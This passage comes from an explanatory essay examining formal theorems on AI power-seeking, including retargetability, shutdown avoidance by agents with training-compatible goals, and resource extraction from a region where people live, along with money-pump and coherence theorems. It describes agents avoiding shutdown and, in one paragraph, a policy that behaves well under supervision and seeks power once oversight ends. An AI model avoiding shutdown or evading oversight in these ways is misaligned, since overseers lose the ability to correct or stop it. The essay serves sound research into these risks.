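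The satisficer differs from the other rules because it strictly favours the fruits under only two of the six permutations, those that make the ghost worth 0. In the other four, the ghost is worth 10 or 5 and exactly one fruit also clears the threshold, so the ghost and the fruits are equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli state in a caption that two-thirds of the permutations strictly favour the fruits under all four rules, which is wrong for the satisficer. Their theorem still holds for it, since ties count for neither side and no permutation strictly favours the ghost. The result also depends on the threshold. If the satisficer required a utility of at least 7, only the outcome worth 10 would qualify, and its column would match the maximizer's.

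The maximizer's column illustrates the proof. Two settings favour the ghost, (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), and swapping those of the ghost and the apple gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). These four settings are all different and all favour a fruit, so the maximizer is 2-retargetable, and at least twice as many settings favour a fruit as favour the ghost.

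The two-to-one count relies on the requirement that the results of the two swaps never coincide. Consider a rule that sends Pac-Man to the ghost under (10, 5, 0), (5, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 5), and to a fruit under the other three settings. Either swap turns every setting that leads to the ghost into one that leads to a fruit. But both swaps produce the same three settings, so the count is three to three. Turner and Tadepalli use a function of this kind to show that their condition against overlaps is needed in general.

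### Rules that do not optimize

A rule that picks one of the three outcomes uniformly at random also meets the condition. It picks a fruit with probability 2/3 and the ghost with probability 1/3, whatever the utilities are. No setting makes the ghost more likely than the two fruits together, so there is nothing to reverse. The theorem therefore covers this rule, even though the rule has no goal and changing its setting does not change its behaviour.

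Another of Turner and Tadepalli's rules uses a number from 1 to 6 in place of a utility function. It sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the number is 1 and to the fruits otherwise, which a switch set by a die roll could do. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers gives five permutations with the required properties, so five times as many numbers lead to the fruits as to the ghost.

By contrast, a rule that always goes to the ghost is not retargetable, and the conclusion is false for it. In the warehouse, a robot on a rail that leads to the shelves never goes to the dock, so it satisfies the condition automatically. If the rail leads to the dock instead, no change to a utility function can divert the robot, and the condition fails. Neither robot optimizes anything, so the condition does not separate optimizers from other systems.

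In some cases the conclusion is also nearly empty. If a rule chooses between the ghost and the fruits by tossing a fair coin, every setting is a tie. The rule therefore counts as retargetable, and the theorem correctly concludes that zero is at least *n* times zero. The word "tend" in the title of the 2022 paper applies to this rule as well as to the maximizer.

For rules that do use utilities, Turner and Tadepalli prove that retargetability follows whenever the choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options and the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller. (The swaps must also leave the full list of available options unchanged.) The proof uses two properties:

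- If we exchange two outcomes and their utilities together, the chances of choosing them are exchanged too. The label "ghost" has no influence of its own.
- Adding options to a set never lowers the chance that the choice falls inside it.

Neither property requires a preference for high utilities over low ones. A rule that picks the outcome whose utility is closest to 4 satisfies both. In the Pac-Man example, it picks the outcome worth 5, so it chooses a fruit in four of the six permutations. The general result also covers an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best. If all options start out equally likely, it also covers *quantilizers*, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options.

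The main conclusion about option sets does not depend on optimality, because the proof still works if we replace optimality with a weaker condition on how choices change when the setting changes. The stubborn rule shows that some condition of this kind is necessary.

### Choosing an outcome and reaching it

However, all these rules select outcomes, and the setup assumes that the selected outcome will happen. But a Pac-Man player chooses only which way to move. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination.

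Suppose a maze has ten junctions in a row. At each one, one exit leads to a ghost and the other leads onwards, and beyond the last junction are 100 safe end screens. The maze therefore has 110 possible outcomes, ten of which are deaths. An agent that picks one of these outcomes at random and knows how to reach it has a 100/110 chance of surviving, about 91 per cent. An agent that picks an exit at random at each junction has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten. Changing this second agent's utility function doesn't change its chance of dying.

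Most of the optimization in this example lies in reaching the chosen outcome rather than in choosing it. Say the agent picks one safe screen at random and then reliably reaches it. Suppose also that random moves, once past the junctions, would be equally likely to end at any safe screen. They would then reach this one with a chance of 1 in 102,400. On Yudkowsky's measure, with random moves as the baseline and only that screen counted as preferred, reaching it scores about 16.6 bits.

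The proof does not require this ability, because it uses only the probabilities of ending up in A or B, however they arise. The robot on the rail to the shelves meets the condition even though it cannot reach anywhere else. The ability matters when we want to show that a real system is retargetable in an environment where the larger set of outcomes is hard to reach.

The same theorem can also give opposite tendencies depending on whether one permutes rewards for actions or rewards for final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts with five possible actions, only one of which is to climb down the ladder. A rule that picks the action with the highest immediate reward is therefore 4-retargetable away from climbing down. If the player dies unless it climbs down, most permutations of action rewards lead to death, whereas most permutations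 of rewards for final outcomes make survival optimal.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider rewards that depend only on the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, because it can then visit other rooms and collect other items. An agent that can bring about any reachable screen and picks the one with the highest reward therefore tends to leave. Across the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the screens, the ratio of those that favor leaving to those that favor staying is at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down. An agent that picks a final screen at random and then finds a policy to produce it also tends to leave.

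A more realistic reward function assigns a value to each kind of item in the final inventory: keys, swords, torches and amulets. Inside the first room, the player can end up with a key or nothing. Outside, it can also end up with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. At least three times as many permutations of the four values then lead a maximizer to leave the room as to stay.

Real learning algorithms may not be retargetable in this way. The basic form of DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on the game. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key, which is needed to open a door out of the room. If so, no permutation of the item values can get DQN out of the room, because it cannot respond to a reward it never receives. DQN is then no more retargetable here than the rule that always goes to the ghost. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed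 for games with rare rewards, explores far better, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be much more retargetable.

They prove a result of this kind for a simpler learner, which chooses among five actions with fixed rewards. It usually takes the action that currently looks best, but on a fraction ε of trials it tries a different one. At the end of training it adopts the best action it has found. If one action is strictly best, the probability that the learner adopts it after *T* trials is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^*T*. With ε at 20 per cent, this lower bound is 99.4 per cent after 100 trials but only 40 per cent after 10. The proof of retargetability requires the probability to be close to 1, so it works for 100 trials but not for 10.

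The proof for this learner therefore relies on a performance assumption, that training nearly always finds the best action. It uses the assumption to show that this one training procedure is retargetable, and then applies the general theorem. The assumption is about the procedure, not directly about the policy it produces, which may be a fixed table of actions. Turner and Tadepalli stress that retargetability is a property of the training procedure, while power-seeking is a property of the trained policy.

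Some settings must be excluded even for a good learner. If every item is worth nothing, permuting the items doesn't change the reward function. A learner that stays in the first room when it receives no reward will then stay there throughout the orbit, which violates the condition.

### Optimal value in the definition of POWER

POWER is the other place where optimization remains, since its definition uses the score of an optimal policy. But it isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent can go to either of two states, one with a POWER of 3/4 and the other with a POWER of 2/3, for evenly distributed rewards and a discount rate of 1. Going to the state with more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3. That state gives access to every lasting outcome that the other does, plus one more, but for most reward functions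 going there first is a detour.

Optimal value can also be an odd measure of what a limited agent can do. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, for example, but it would be strange to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues construct an environment with an enormous number of actions. In one part of it, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the other part, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the actions that lead to the third and fourth.

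With evenly distributed rewards and a discount rate of 1, the left side has a POWER of 2/3 and the right side 3/4, because an optimal policy can reach three end states from the right. But an agent that does not know the rare actions can reach only one end state from the right. If we use its policy in the calculation, the right side falls to 1/2 and the left side stays at 2/3. The agent is therefore better off on the left, which has less POWER in the original sense.

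Turner and colleagues propose a definition of POWER for agents that may not act optimally. It replaces the optimal policy with the policy returned by any function that takes a reward function as input, even one that returns random actions for every reward function. POWER can therefore be defined without optimality, but the result is a different quantity, and the original theorems do not automatically apply to it.

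The 2022 theorem does not need an account of how well an agent can achieve goals, because POWER does not appear in its statement. It compares two sets, A and B, and the claim that reaching the larger one involves gaining or keeping power is a separate assumption. That assumption is plausible for Pac-Man, who can do nothing once he is dead. But the theorem applies equally well to sets unrelated to power, such as one flavour of ice cream for A and two others for B. Results stated in terms of POWER do need an account of how well an agent can achieve goals, since their conclusions cannot be stated without one.

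### The word "retargetability"

Turner has said that he uses "retargetability" in a sense similar to Flint's in *The ground of optimization*, except that the change need not be microscopic. It only has to be a change in a single parameter of the procedure.

The formal condition also does not require a basin of attraction, a small target set or recovery from disturbances, so a system can be retargetable in the 2022 sense without being an optimizing system. One example is the random chooser, which is not an optimizing system because it ends up somewhere different each time. An optimizing system can also be retargetable in Flint's sense but fail the 2022 condition. A robot might have a switch that determines which of two chargers in the dock it returns to, even if someone pushes it off course. Flicking the switch changes its target, so it is retargetable in Flint's sense. But it always ends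 up in the dock, so nothing retargets it from the dock to the shelves.

Flint's definition therefore supplied a word and an intuition, but the proof does not use it. The formal condition is closer to what Lakatos called a proof-generated concept. Turner arrived at it by asking which features of an optimal policy the 2021 argument had used, much as the concept of a "simple" solid came out of Cauchy's proof.

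A definition of optimization would be more useful here if someone proved that every optimizing system of a certain type meets the permutation condition. Turner and Tadepalli only speculate about something similar. They suggest that learning and planning algorithms often impress people because users can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another, so they expect better algorithms to be more retargetable. They support this with a contrast between DQN and Go-Explore and a few worked examples, but they offer no theorem connecting how good an algorithm is to how retargetable it is.

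## What do other results on power-seeking assume about the agent?

The retargetability theorem covers almost any decision rule, even one that picks outcomes at random. Most other formal results on power-seeking assume an agent that maximizes utility or reward, and they differ mainly in where its goal comes from. One model uses a single given utility function, another draws a goal from those that fit the agent's training, and two more draw goals at random from all possible ones. As before, we can test whether each result depends on maximization by replacing the maximizer with a weaker agent.

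### A maximizer among regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a deterministic model of a universe divided into regions, each with its own state. At every time step, an agent allocates resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can consume or produce resources. Its utility is a sum with one term for each region's final state, and by definition it follows a strategy that maximizes this sum.

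Suppose the state of one region has no effect on the agent's utility. Suppose too that the agent can extract resources there without using up more than it gains, and that these resources allow a better result elsewhere than it could otherwise get. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. If the region's state does affect the agent's utility, the conclusion still holds as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the agent could lose there.

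Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose its home region has ten 0s and a weight of one, and a region where people live has ten 1s and a weight of zero. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, the best it can do is burn five bits at home and flip the other five, which scores 5. If it burns all ten of the people's bits, it can flip every bit at home and score 10.

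The proof also covers agents that fall somewhat short of the maximum score. Any strategy that leaves the people's region alone falls at least 5 points short, so an agent whose regret is below 5 has to take something from it. To score 6, the agent must burn at least two of the people's bits. In general, if a region's resources can improve the result by some amount, every agent whose regret is smaller than that amount extracts some of them. But the proof still needs some assumption about how well the agent maximizes, since an agent that accepts 5 points can leave the region alone.

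Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a literal maximizer would have to be more or less omniscient. They expect that a powerful system that only approximates one would also strip the region of resources if it could work out how, but their model can't be used to determine when a particular limited algorithm would start doing so. A regret bound doesn't solve this problem, because assuming one means assuming that the agent already performs well.

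### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider an agent whose training narrows down its possible goals but doesn't determine a single one. They call a reward function training-compatible if the agent's actions during training were the best available under that function. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end were both compatible with what the agent did. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

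The theorem puts such an agent in a new state, from which it cannot reach any state it saw in training. It can shut down or carry on. The main assumptions are these:

- the agent follows an optimal policy for some training-compatible reward function;
- no reward is negative;
- the shutdown state pays its reward once, whereas the agent can return to some other states repeatedly;
- the agent discounts later rewards lightly enough that, for *n* of those other states, the discounted number of visits can exceed one.

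For example, if a shelf is three steps away and the robot can stay there once it arrives, the discounted number of visits is γ²/(1 − γ), which exceeds one when γ is above about 0.62.

Therefore, for any compatible reward function, at least *n* times as many of its compatible permutations favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down. If training is equally likely to produce each compatible goal, and we ignore ties, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90 per cent for nine suitable states.

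The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can revisit. If shutting down was optimal, its single reward must have been the larger of the two. After the swap, the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly, so shutting down is no longer optimal. The swap doesn't change any reward the agent received in training, so Krakovna and Kramar also count the new goal as compatible. The new goal would not always be compatible if it also had to explain what the agent avoided. Suppose the robot passed a door to the new area every night and never opened it. If a swap put a large reward behind that door, the robot's behaviour in training would be hard to explain.

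Unlike the retargetability theorem, this result requires an agent that prefers more reward to less. Suppose the robot can shut down or go straight to one of three shelves and stay there, and these four options have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutting down gives its reward once, while a shelf gives its reward at every step, so with a discount rate of 0.9, staying at a shelf is worth ten times its reward. A robot that maximizes reward never shuts down, and neither does one that always takes its second-best option. A robot that minimizes reward shuts down under all 24 arrangements, because shutting down is worth at most 4 and any shelf is worth at least 10. If shutting down also gave its reward at every step, the minimizer would shut down in only six of the 24.

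The first simplifying assumption Krakovna and Kramar list is that the agent "learns a goal during the training process". They describe a goal as a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, but for the theorem they treat it as a reward function. The proof uses only the resulting policy.

The 90 per cent figure comes from drawing goals evenly rather than drawing actions evenly. If training instead produced a table of actions and filled in the entry for the new state by tossing a coin between shutting down and carrying on, the chance of shutdown would be one half, however many shelves there were. We could still describe this robot as having a compatible goal whichever way the coin landed, since a large enough reward for shutdown makes shutdown optimal. So having a goal is not enough to produce the 90 per cent figure.

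### Desires drawn at random

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes that the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The agent's desires assign a utility to every way the world could turn out. Gallow draws these utilities independently, from distributions that have the same average and are symmetric around it. The paper makes no assumptions about training.

If there are only two acts and no later choices, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one act is to acquire resources and the other is to do nothing. This is because reflecting every number about the average reverses the agent's preference, and the reflected desires are as likely as the originals.

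With three or more acts, the agent is biased towards those that leave less to chance. If one act has a certain result, another has two equally likely results and a third has four, and the desires follow identical normal distributions, the agent chooses these acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. An average over several results tends to fall near the middle, so it is less often the highest or lowest of the three.

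Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent sees one of five prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If nothing else distinguishes the prizes, the agent takes the first only if it prefers that prize to all the others, which has probability 1/5. This isn't a bias towards survival, because it also favours playing Russian roulette over a safe option that ends the game, if surviving each round leads to another choice.

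These results depend on the agent in different ways:

- An agent that tosses a coin between two acts still chooses each half the time, but it has none of the biases.
- An agent that always picks the lowest expected utility has the same biases as a maximizer, because reversing randomly drawn desires gives randomly drawn desires.
- A cautious agent that judges each act by its worst result breaks the even split between two acts. It prefers a certain result to an even lottery between two others with a probability of 2/3, assuming identical distributions.
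- If the agent expected to pick at random among the later prizes, waiting would be just another lottery, and it would wait only half the time. The bias towards more choices therefore requires an agent that expects to choose well later.

Expected-utility maximization also doesn't specify how an agent should treat its own future choices. In one of Gallow's cases, a perfect predictor gave the agent 100 paperclips yesterday if it foresaw that the agent would hand over one paperclip today. The agent treats its own choices as evidence about the prediction, and it can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning what the prediction was. Without a commitment, an agent that learned the prediction would refuse to hand over a paperclip, because doing so would then be a pure loss, and the predictor would have foreseen this. An agent that plans around its later refusal therefore gives up the 90, hands over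 one more and ends up 9 ahead. An agent that can commit to a plan learns the prediction, hands over one paperclip anyway and ends up 99 ahead. The agent that can't commit therefore does better by avoiding free information, which is a standard example of a useful means.

Gallow finds that randomly drawn desires also favour keeping one's desires in many simple decisions. This result assumes that the agent judges a change of desires by its current desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the more general claim that a rational agent tends to preserve its goals because doing so makes it better at achieving them.

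In an online reply about a draft of the paper, Gallow said that the assumption about rationality was standard expected utility theory, and suggested that objections should target the distribution over desires instead.

### Degrees of convergence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) also starts from an expected-utility maximizer with randomly generated utilities, but assumes less about how they are generated. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, give every range of utility functions some probability, and give zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events. Its power at any position depends on which lotteries over final outcomes it can bring about from there.

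Tarsney defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two positions. A ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every permitted distribution. Which strength holds depends on how "position X gives more power than position Y" is defined.

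| Why X gives more power than Y | Convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Strict |
| X also allows a small shift of probability in any direction from each of Y's lotteries | Absolute |
| X offers a copy of Y's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | Weak |
| X also allows a small shift in any direction from each relabelled lottery | Strict |

The absolute result assumes much less than expected-utility maximization. Whatever lottery the agent would pick in Y, X offers one with a slightly higher chance of a better outcome and a slightly lower chance of a worse one. Any agent that always prefers such an improvement and reliably carries out its plan will choose X. Expected-utility maximizers have both properties, but other agents can have them too. The strict results fail for an agent that tosses a coin between X and Y, but hold for one that minimizes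 expected utility, for the same reason as Gallow's.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions can be weakly convergent while its strict part is strictly convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome and then face equal chances of the other three. In another, it can raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it can avoid that outcome, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on which type is more common.

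For this reason, Tarsney expects the results to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney also considers agents that dislike the act of seeking power itself, a possibility that would rule out absolute convergence. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to like the act as to dislike it, so Tarsney thinks the weaker forms of convergence may still hold, though the paper doesn't prove this. Tarsney is also sceptical of the argument that others could exploit agents that don't maximize expected utility, and that optimization would therefore eliminate such agents.

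### From the theorems to trained systems

Turner and colleagues used optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents and left extending the theory to learned policies for future work. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that training by reward does not generally produce *reward optimizers*. The essay defines these as agents that get a lot of reward and reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If a system is rewarded for eating pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would rather have the reward than the pizza. A note from 2023 limits the essay to a family of methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a model of the environment.

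This undermines any argument that applies a theorem about optimal policies to a trained system by using the training reward as the theorem's reward function. It doesn't undermine Krakovna and Kramar's result, which allows the learned goal to differ from the training reward, or the retargetability theorem, which doesn't assume optimality. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would give a trained agent different internal goals, which would make training retargetable. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that this speculation goes well beyond what they proved.

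Thorstad does not dispute that artificial agents maximize expected utility, but notes that this may not be obvious. Thorstad's objections are mostly about goals. One is that an agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too. But a utility function can include such scruples. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem specifies how strong they must be to prevent the agent from taking a region's resources, though it does not estimate how strong an AI system's scruples would be.

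Thorstad also suggests protecting the region by making the agent averse to risk, bounding its utility or adding moral side-constraints. Risk aversion makes no difference in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, because nothing there is uncertain. The model has finitely many states, so every utility function is already bounded, and a bound helps only if it shrinks the gain below the loss. The theorem does not apply to an agent whose side-constraint forbids touching the region, because that agent no longer chooses the best of all feasible strategies.

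Another objection, which Thorstad calls the wise fool problem, is that the theorems are supposed to apply to agents clever enough to disempower humanity, yet they use reinforcement learning models that are too simple even for human thought. But the proofs place no limit on how an agent thinks. The theorem covers a sophisticated reasoner that follows an optimal policy for some reward function on states, and Tarsney's results do not use reinforcement learning at all. The objection is more convincing as a criticism of how the theorems model goals. A reward function that assigns a separate number to every state, and permutations that shuffle those numbers freely, may be a poor model of what such a reasoner values.

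Thorstad develops this point in the June 2026 restatement, arguing that a count of permutations matters only if the agent could easily have had the permuted values. Someone who helps an old lady across the street might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers makes robbery the better choice, but it doesn't follow that this person was lucky not to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of harmful permutations without making harm much more likely.

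Krakovna and Kramar offer a partial answer, since they permute only the rewards that training left open. But in their model, training leaves the rewards of all unseen states open, so it teaches the agent nothing about those states. Someone who has learned not to rob old ladies will probably not rob an old man either, even if they have never met one. The disagreement is therefore largely about how learned values generalize, and the theorem assumes that they don't carry over to unseen states.

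*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a policy with misaligned goals may behave well during training because it expects its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. The resulting high reward would reinforce those goals, and the policy could seek power more directly once it detected that training was over. This argument doesn't rely on random goals, but it assumes much more about the agent than the theorems do, including that it can predict its supervisors and recognize when their oversight has ended.

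### Assumptions about goals and environments

A theorem that assumes less about the agent covers more systems, but its conclusion depends more on the distribution over goals and the structure of the environment. Thorstad demonstrates this with an environment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state represents something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most permutations favour entering it.

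A sensible agent would plausibly value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but this is an assumption about goals, and it rules out the free permutations that the theorem relies on. To keep the original conclusion about shutdown, one would have to argue that goals distinguish more between the states outside Dreamland than between those inside it.

Thorstad concluded from Gallow's results that an argument for dangerous power-seeking needs more substantive assumptions about agents and what motivates them. Assuming that the agent is a better optimizer does not supply the missing assumptions about its motives. In the universe of bits, a perfect maximizer burns all ten of the people's bits if each has a weight of 0.4, and burns none if each has a weight of 0.6.

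## Do money-pump and coherence theorems assume that the agent has a goal?

Most of the power-seeking results assume an agent that maximizes expected utility, and people often cite coherence theorems to justify that assumption. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) sets out the usual argument. Its first premise is that an agent is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy if we can't represent it as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies, and the conclusion is that we will be able to represent them as maximizing expected utility. Thornley traces the argument to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who wanted to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities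 rather than from axioms.

Thornley objects that no theorem supports the first step. The exact statements of the theorems show why none does and where they involve a goal.

### Preferences in, utilities out

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires preferences between lotteries to be complete, transitive, independent and continuous. Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the system either strictly prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity covers indifference as well as strict preference. If *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z is the lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise, the other two axioms have these exact forms:

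- if the system strictly prefers X to Y, it strictly prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1 (independence);
- if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it strictly prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and strictly prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z (continuity).

The four axioms are sufficient for a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the system does, and they are also necessary.

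The warehouse robot illustrates the proof. Its utility for the dock was 0.4 because it found the dock exactly as good as a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of its best outcome, shelf A, and a 60 per cent chance of its worst, a night in the corridor. The axioms guarantee an equally good lottery of this kind for every outcome. The one for shelf B might give a 20 per cent chance of shelf A. Independence lets us replace an outcome inside a lottery with its equivalent, so an even lottery between the dock and shelf B becomes a 30 per cent chance of shelf A. We can reduce every lottery to a single chance of shelf A in this way, and the robot prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

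Every step of this proof rearranges a ranking without referring to an action, a search or a target, and the ranking doesn't have to guide behaviour. A spreadsheet that ranks lotteries over parcels by expected weight satisfies all four axioms, with weight as the utility function. To get from the ranking to behaviour, we have to add the assumption that the system chooses what it ranks highest. A robot that always takes its least preferred option can also satisfy the axioms, but it doesn't maximize the utility function that represents its preferences.

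In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the probabilities are given as part of the lotteries. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) explains that in Leonard Savage's theorem, the result of each option depends on an unknown state of the world, and the theorem derives a probability distribution over those states, rather than assuming one, along with a utility function. Suppose a robot is indifferent between staking a prize on a coin landing heads and staking it on tails, but would rather stake it on the door jamming. Its derived probability for a jam is then above one half. Savage's axioms, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, are conditions on preferences, and none of them involves a loss.

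Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem*, from statistics, does start with a goal, in the form of a loss function that measures how bad each action is in each possible state of the world. A decision rule picks an action for each observation. A rule is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and rules may choose at random, a rule is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility (the negative of the loss) for some probability distribution that gives every state a positive chance.

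Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the door will open and can't find out. The dock scores 2 either way, and trying for shelf A scores 5 if the door opens and 0 if it jams. A third option, waiting beside the door, scores 3 if it opens and 0.5 if it jams. Neither of the other options dominates waiting, but tossing a coin between them does, because it averages 3.5 if the door opens and 1 if it jams. Waiting is never the best option, whatever the chance of a jam. The proof generalizes this by plotting each rule's scores as a point. The rules and their mixtures fill a region without dents, and an undominated rule lies on its outer edge. A straight line can touch the region there without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives the probabilities under which that rule is a best option.

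This theorem takes the goal as an input, in the form of the loss function. It assumes only that the system is undominated, which is a much weaker condition than zero regret in a known environment. A robot bolted to the dock meets this condition, because no other rule does at least as well in both states. The dock is the best choice for anyone who thinks a jam is at least 60 per cent likely.

Thornley accepts that the complete class theorem refers to dominated strategies, but points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent must have them. Dutch book arguments also refer to losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60 per cent chance will pay 60p for a £1 bet on each, and so pays £1.20 to win £1. This shows that the two probabilities should add up to 1.

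### Paying to go round in a circle

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent who violates the axioms can be led into a loss. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a candidate for a university post in 1955. The candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But the candidate prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. The dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges $20 each time. Each swap is worth more than $20 to the candidate, who accepts all three and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

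The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with a penny fee per swap and warns that this form of the argument has a serious flaw. One difficulty is that a candidate who knows about all three offers can foresee accepting the last one, so accepting the second would leave them with A and $60 less. They would rather keep C, so they refuse the second swap. They have paid $20 for a contract they prefer to A, so they haven't been exploited.

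Gustafsson therefore changes the sequence. The dean first offers to end the meeting for $20, with the candidate keeping A. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A at no charge, and if the candidate refuses that as well, C in exchange for A. The candidate reasons backwards:

1. At the last offer, they would take C over A.
2. At the middle offer, they would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B.
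3. At the first offer, they are therefore choosing between B and A less $20, and they prefer A less $20.

So the candidate pays $20, but could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson chains many small payments together to bring the total above $1,000,000.

Backward reasoning usually requires an agent to trust itself to choose rationally even at points it could reach only by making a mistake. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this by using problems in which the recommended choice ends the trading at once. The agent then needs to be rational, and to expect to be rational, only at points it can reach without a mistake.

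The argument still depends on what Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*: only the options still open at a given point affect which choice is rational there. A candidate who resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and did so, would keep A for free. Gustafsson replies that this candidate prefers C to A at the last offer, so refusing it means acting against their own preference. If the resolution works by changing that preference, the candidate avoids the loss only because their preferences are no longer cyclic, which suggests that the cycle caused the loss.

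These are arguments about rationality, but a related result is a genuine theorem. In the comments on Thornley's post, Rohin Shah considers a system that has, for any two situations, an amount of money it would pay to move from the first to the second. A negative amount means that somebody would have to pay the system. Suppose the amounts for a round trip never add up to more than zero, so that no round trip is a money pump. Then if the system would pay to go from situation 1 to situation 2, and from 2 to 3, somebody would have to pay it to go from 3 back to 1, because otherwise the three amounts would add up to more than zero.

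This theorem does not require an agent. Consider a kiosk that swaps used phones according to a printed table. If the kiosk pays £10 to exchange model A for model B, £10 to exchange B for C, and £10 to exchange C for A, a customer can take £30 from it on every round. If every payment is instead derived from a single list of prices, the payments in each round trip add up to zero, so nobody can money-pump the kiosk. The kiosk has no goal in either case, and its owner bears any loss.

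Thornley agreed that Shah's result is a theorem but denied that it is a coherence theorem, because it only rules out cycles and doesn't produce a utility function. Shah found this definition odd and added that English summaries of theorems normally leave out some hypotheses. Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title straightforwardly wrong. But Shah and Thornley agreed on the mathematics, including that Shah's theorem assumes completeness, because it gives the system a price for every exchange.

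### When the agent cannot compare

An agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always chooses one of two things when it has to. Thornley distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a strict preference. Suppose it prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor its long-lost wedding album to the other. If it is indifferent, it will prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still prefers neither when the dollar is added, it has a *preferential gap*, which violates completeness. The agent may then pick one arbitrarily, but that doesn't make it indifferent.

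This test reveals incompleteness only under certain rationality conditions. For example, someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and remain indifferent when the trip to Boston costs a dollar. Their preferences could then be complete but intransitive. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions for tests of this kind.

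Now let A be the egg, A-minus the egg less a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for B and then, if the agent accepts, to swap B for A-minus. The agent's preferences allow both swaps but don't require either, and an agent that makes both has lost a dollar for nothing. If it settles each choice by tossing a fair coin, it loses the dollar a quarter of the time and stops at B another quarter of the time. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997.

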